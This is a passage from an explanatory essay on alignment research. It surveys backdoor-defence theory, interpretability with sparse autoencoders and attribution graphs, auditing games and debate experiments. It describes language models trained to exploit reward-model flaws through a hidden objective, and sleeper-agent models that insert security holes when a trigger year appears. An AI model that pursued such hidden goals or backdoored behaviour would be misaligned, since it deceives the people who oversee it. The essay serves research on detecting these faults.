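This is good evidence that structural analysis can find failures too rare for sampling to find, but only in networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the method doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

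The centre plans to watch training and record structure as it appears, partly because scrambled weights might be unreadable afterwards. According to its overview, researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of limited length has to include any hidden scheming by the system, even though the scheming contributes nothing to the performance being explained.

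### A game about backdoors

A rare failure can also be deliberate. A backdoor is a change that makes a system behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues turn defence into a game:

1. The attacker picks a function from an agreed class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
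2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a tiny fraction of inputs.
4. The defender receives the trigger and one of the two functions, and has to decide whether it is the altered one.

The class is defendable if the defender almost always wins. Defendability is closely related to learnability. A class is learnable if some algorithm can see a function's values on enough random inputs and then predict its other values accurately.

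Suppose the two functions differ on one input in a million. The defender runs the function it received on 10,000 random inputs. With probability at least 99%, the functions differ on none of them, so the results match the original function's. A learning algorithm that is right 99% of the time can use these results to predict the original's answer on the trigger. If the received function gives a different answer, the defender declares it altered. The defender is wrong at most about 2% of the time. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that the learning algorithm gets wrong.

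Any efficiently learnable class of functions is therefore also efficiently defendable, but the reverse does not always hold. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. AISI asks theorists to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Such a class would show that a defender can gain something by reading a function's description instead of relearning the function from examples.

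### Problems that need no machine learning

A mathematician can start on several of these problems from the definitions alone. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center found mechanistic methods for estimating how often a random vector satisfies a list of random linear conditions and how often a random logical formula is true. Neither problem is defined in terms of neural networks. Dunbar was an undergraduate when he worked with Aaronson on random networks.

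Neyman has also used complexity theory to pose a question about training. Suppose training turns a long string x of data and random choices into a much shorter model. Someone who has x may be able to answer questions about the model that are hard to answer from the model alone. Neyman asks whether there is always a summary of x that is about as short as the model, is easy to compute, and keeps these questions easy to answer.

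Aaronson found a possible counterexample based on factoring. Let N be the product of two large primes, and let the model be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. Each question is to find the remainder when cˣ is divided by N, for some other number c. For N = 15 and x = 1,003, you only need to know that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, since 7¹⁰⁰³ and 7³ both leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 15. The number 8 is (3 − 1) × (5 − 1), so finding the equivalent shortcut for a large N seems to require the factors of N. A quantum computer could find them with Shor's algorithm, so the counterexample would fail if training and explanation could use a quantum computer.

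The Alignment Research Center has also turned random networks into a public contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states the task as a single formula for the average output. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and may use language models as much as they like. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the current phase have 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, and submissions close on 17 October 2026. The computing budget allows roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Entrants therefore know the rules and the score to beat, much as in a query problem.

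Other parts of the plan still need an insider. The centre's methods assume inputs from a known distribution, but no known formula describes the questions people ask a chatbot. According to the centre's overview, the work on real data currently requires too much background to hand to academics. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, so Aaronson's objection about formalisation also applies.

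### Whether theory can move deep learning

A broader criticism is that deep learning has advanced by experiment, so theorems are unlikely to change it. Aaronson agrees that recent progress in alignment has been "almost entirely empirical", but he still wants theory because methods with only experimental support may fail on systems much more capable than those tested.

Calculations have sometimes shaped practice. With ReLU, each layer loses about half of the signal, measured by its average square, so only about a billionth would remain after 30 layers. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues proposed doubling the variance of the starting weights to compensate, and this became a standard way to set up networks. Dunbar and Aaronson use a generalised version of this rule. However, the calculation is only a few lines long and describes a network before training begins.

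Theory also helped Wu and colleagues design their method. Analyzing its errors led them to track a few extra statistics, and when they removed these in an experiment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. Theory and experiment supported each other, as they did in quantum error correction. But the best theorems about estimation apply to untrained networks, whereas the threshold theorem applies to the devices that engineers are building. The criticism therefore understates what theory can do, but it is fair about what these theorems have done for trained networks so far.

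## Features and planted faults as shared objects for experiments

Research on debate and heuristic arguments begins with definitions. Other alignment research begins with an object that several groups can examine, such as a part of a trained network or a model in which someone has planted a fault. Outsiders could contribute to this research without a shared theory, provided that different groups agree on what they find in the object.

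Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have a vocabulary similar to that of qubits and gates. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step programme at Anthropic. Researchers first identify features, the building blocks a network uses in its computations, and then describe the circuits through which features interact to produce an output. Researchers have to find the features of each network by experiment, whereas a textbook can define a qubit in a sentence.

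Single neurons make poor building blocks because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition, which is different from quantum superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, x, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that tries to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

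1. The encoder calculates a strength zᵢ for each of the m features in the dictionary. No strength is negative, and most should be 0.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b. Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and b is a fixed offset.

In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises the average of

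L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, discourages the use of many features, and λ sets its strength. The dictionary is often 16 to 64 times as long as x. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1. A newer type, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

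### Different seeds find different features

Replacing one universal gate set with another does not change BQP. The smallest comparable change to an autoencoder is a new random seed, which alters only its initial weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 46 degrees of its partner's. Only 42% of the features were shared by this measure. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

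Even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single run probably misses features that a person could understand. However, agreement was higher among autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

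The disagreement may also be less serious than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

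Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same region. Similarly, one person can measure positions on a flat map along north and east, and another along north-east and south-east. They share no axis, but each can convert the other's measurements exactly. If features worked like this, researchers could translate between runs as engineers translate between gate sets.

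The evidence for this is partial. The unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that was trained to recognise unstable directions in one run and worked almost as well on another.

### Larger dictionaries change the units

Researchers can also change the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared GPT-2 autoencoders whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

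Small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder did noticeably worse on text that activated it. Adding the missing features generally improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions.

Large dictionaries had a different fault. They combined concepts, because the loss function can penalise one combined feature less than two separate ones. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, so a blue square gives x = (1, 1). Two separate features of strength 1 reconstruct this exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature with direction (1/√2, 1/√2) and strength √2 also reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Covering every pairing of three colours and three shapes takes nine combined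 features instead of six separate ones, so a larger dictionary has more room for combined features.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. On average, it used about four parts from a list of 2,304 to describe each of 49,152 features. These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. A quantum programmer can also treat several gates as one, but the combined matrix is exact, so the circuit gives the same results whether the single gate or its components are treated as basic.

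### Planted features and partly random autoencoders

Agreement between runs would not show that the features are real, because every run could make the same mistake. A better test uses data whose features are already known, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in practice, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted directions, mostly the most common ones. TopK recovered the most, at 43%, although Paulo and Belrose had found it less stable across seeds than L1.

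Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, the feature directions started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where they began. The handicapped autoencoders scored nearly as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Handicapped autoencoder |
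|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a text description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own units. They do not mean that ordinary features are random, because training can still improve a direction that can move by 37 degrees.

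### Google DeepMind's practical test

Features could be useful without being canonical. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help to detect harmful requests, even when users disguise them with tricks absent from the training data. The researchers expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to work well on new tricks because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

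Instead, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect on the new tricks. Detectors using five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, citing this result and similar ones from other groups. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising.

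Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the detector's failure in this test was weak evidence against the list of features, because even a perfect list might not help a detector generalise. He saw more promise in tasks where a person uses the meaning of a feature, such as correcting a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Someone can find the gender features and switch them off without any data labelled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the example less impressive. His objection is a fair defence of autoencoders as a theory, but an engineer choosing a detector would still use the linear probe.

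### The case for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tried to show how features produce a particular answer. They trained a relative of the autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the network's neurons. With this replacement, an 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts. The prompts were moderately hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was very confident.

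To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for the remaining errors, so that the output matches the original network's exactly. They also hold fixed the network's attention, the part that determines which earlier words it draws on. One feature's influence on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with strength 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1 to the other's input. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows and omits the minor ones. When the researchers changed a feature inside the original network, the effects mostly matched the arrows.

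Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, defend the method by comparing interpretability to biology. Biologists use several imperfect descriptions at different levels, and researchers can already answer useful questions about networks with existing "microscopes". Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's small model Gemma 2 activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

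Several groups have rebuilt the tools for making attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings, so laboratories can share the method. Its descriptions of a model's behaviour agree less well with those from other methods. Goodfire used it to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Its researchers found many narrow rules, such as a feature active only for years ending close to 11, which differed somewhat from an earlier account of the same behaviour. Similarly, other work suggests that language models add numbers by placing them on a helix and using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show something more like a lookup table.

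Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They add that a graph shows how the network computes a particular sum, such as 57 + 39, rather than how it does addition in general, and that the corrections for errors often hide the important steps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled one gap by extending the graphs to attention.

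By 2026, few of these researchers still claimed that features were to neural networks what qubits are to quantum circuits. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team Nanda leads no longer aimed to understand a model completely and now measured its progress on practical tasks. Nanda told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Research on autoencoders continues with more modest aims. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled features from many runs into a more stable dictionary without making its reconstructions worse.

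### A model with a hidden objective

Unlike features, a planted fault gives researchers an agreed right answer. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an auditing game based on this idea. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated rater used in RLHF, even where the rater was wrong.

The researchers first trained the model on documents that described the rater's supposed flaws, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit other flaws from the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just separate habits.

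Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, talked with the model, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and failed to find the objective. The difference in access probably explains the result, but only one team had limited access, so we can't rule out that the others were better at the task.

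Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability in this game. The game therefore showed that an audit can work, but it was weaker evidence that autoencoders in particular are useful.

### What an outsider needs, and what carries over

An auditor can search for a planted fault without a theory of deep learning, because the question is concrete and the people who planted the fault can check the answer. The auditor does need access to the model, however, and the teams that succeeded had weights and training data that AI companies rarely give to outsiders.

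Smaller open models are much easier to study. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia, which runs the software, had made over 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Reading an attribution graph takes more experience, since even a simplified one can have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. The artificial problem with 3,200 planted directions is more accessible, because a statistician could start on it from the description alone.

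Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A follow-up study found that a linear probe could predict almost perfectly when such a model would misbehave. The researchers warned that their method of planting the fault might have made it unusually easy to detect.

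The auditing game has a similar weakness. Its training data included documents about the flaws the model exploited, so auditors could find them by searching the data. A natural fault might develop from thousands of slightly wrong rewards, without any document describing it. It might not amount to a single objective, and then nobody could say whether an auditor had found it. A method that misses planted faults is a poor candidate for finding natural ones, but success on planted faults doesn't guarantee success on natural ones.

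Google DeepMind's team found a fault in their data that nobody had planted. While building their detector, they noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could score well without recognising harm. The team corrected the data. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though other researchers have found similar faults with simpler methods.

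### People in place of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed a shared experiment that required no neural network. They noted that debate depends on human judges, whose biases nobody can work out from theory. Language models could not yet argue in ordinary language, so people would play both the debaters and the judge. A psychologist could run such an experiment without knowing any machine learning.

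The experimenters must know the right answer to the task, the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. In an early trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only one pixel from each debater, revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won these informal games by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture.

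A judge could expose the liar in a debate by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people are slow to invent details. This may not work on AI systems, which might invent them quickly. Irving and Askell also tried a debate about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

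They wanted social scientists to find out whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. Their model was forecasting research, which had identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years.

In a post accompanying their proposal, *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists full time. Experiments with people soon revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes, who described the problem, also worked at OpenAI, so the finding is better evidence that the experiments are valuable than that outsiders can run them.

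Language models can now argue, so the original reason for using human debaters no longer applies. The questions about judges remain, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 study still used human judges while Claude argued both sides. A psychologist can still contribute to this kind of study without examining the model's internals, but needs a collaborator or a paid service to supply the debaters.
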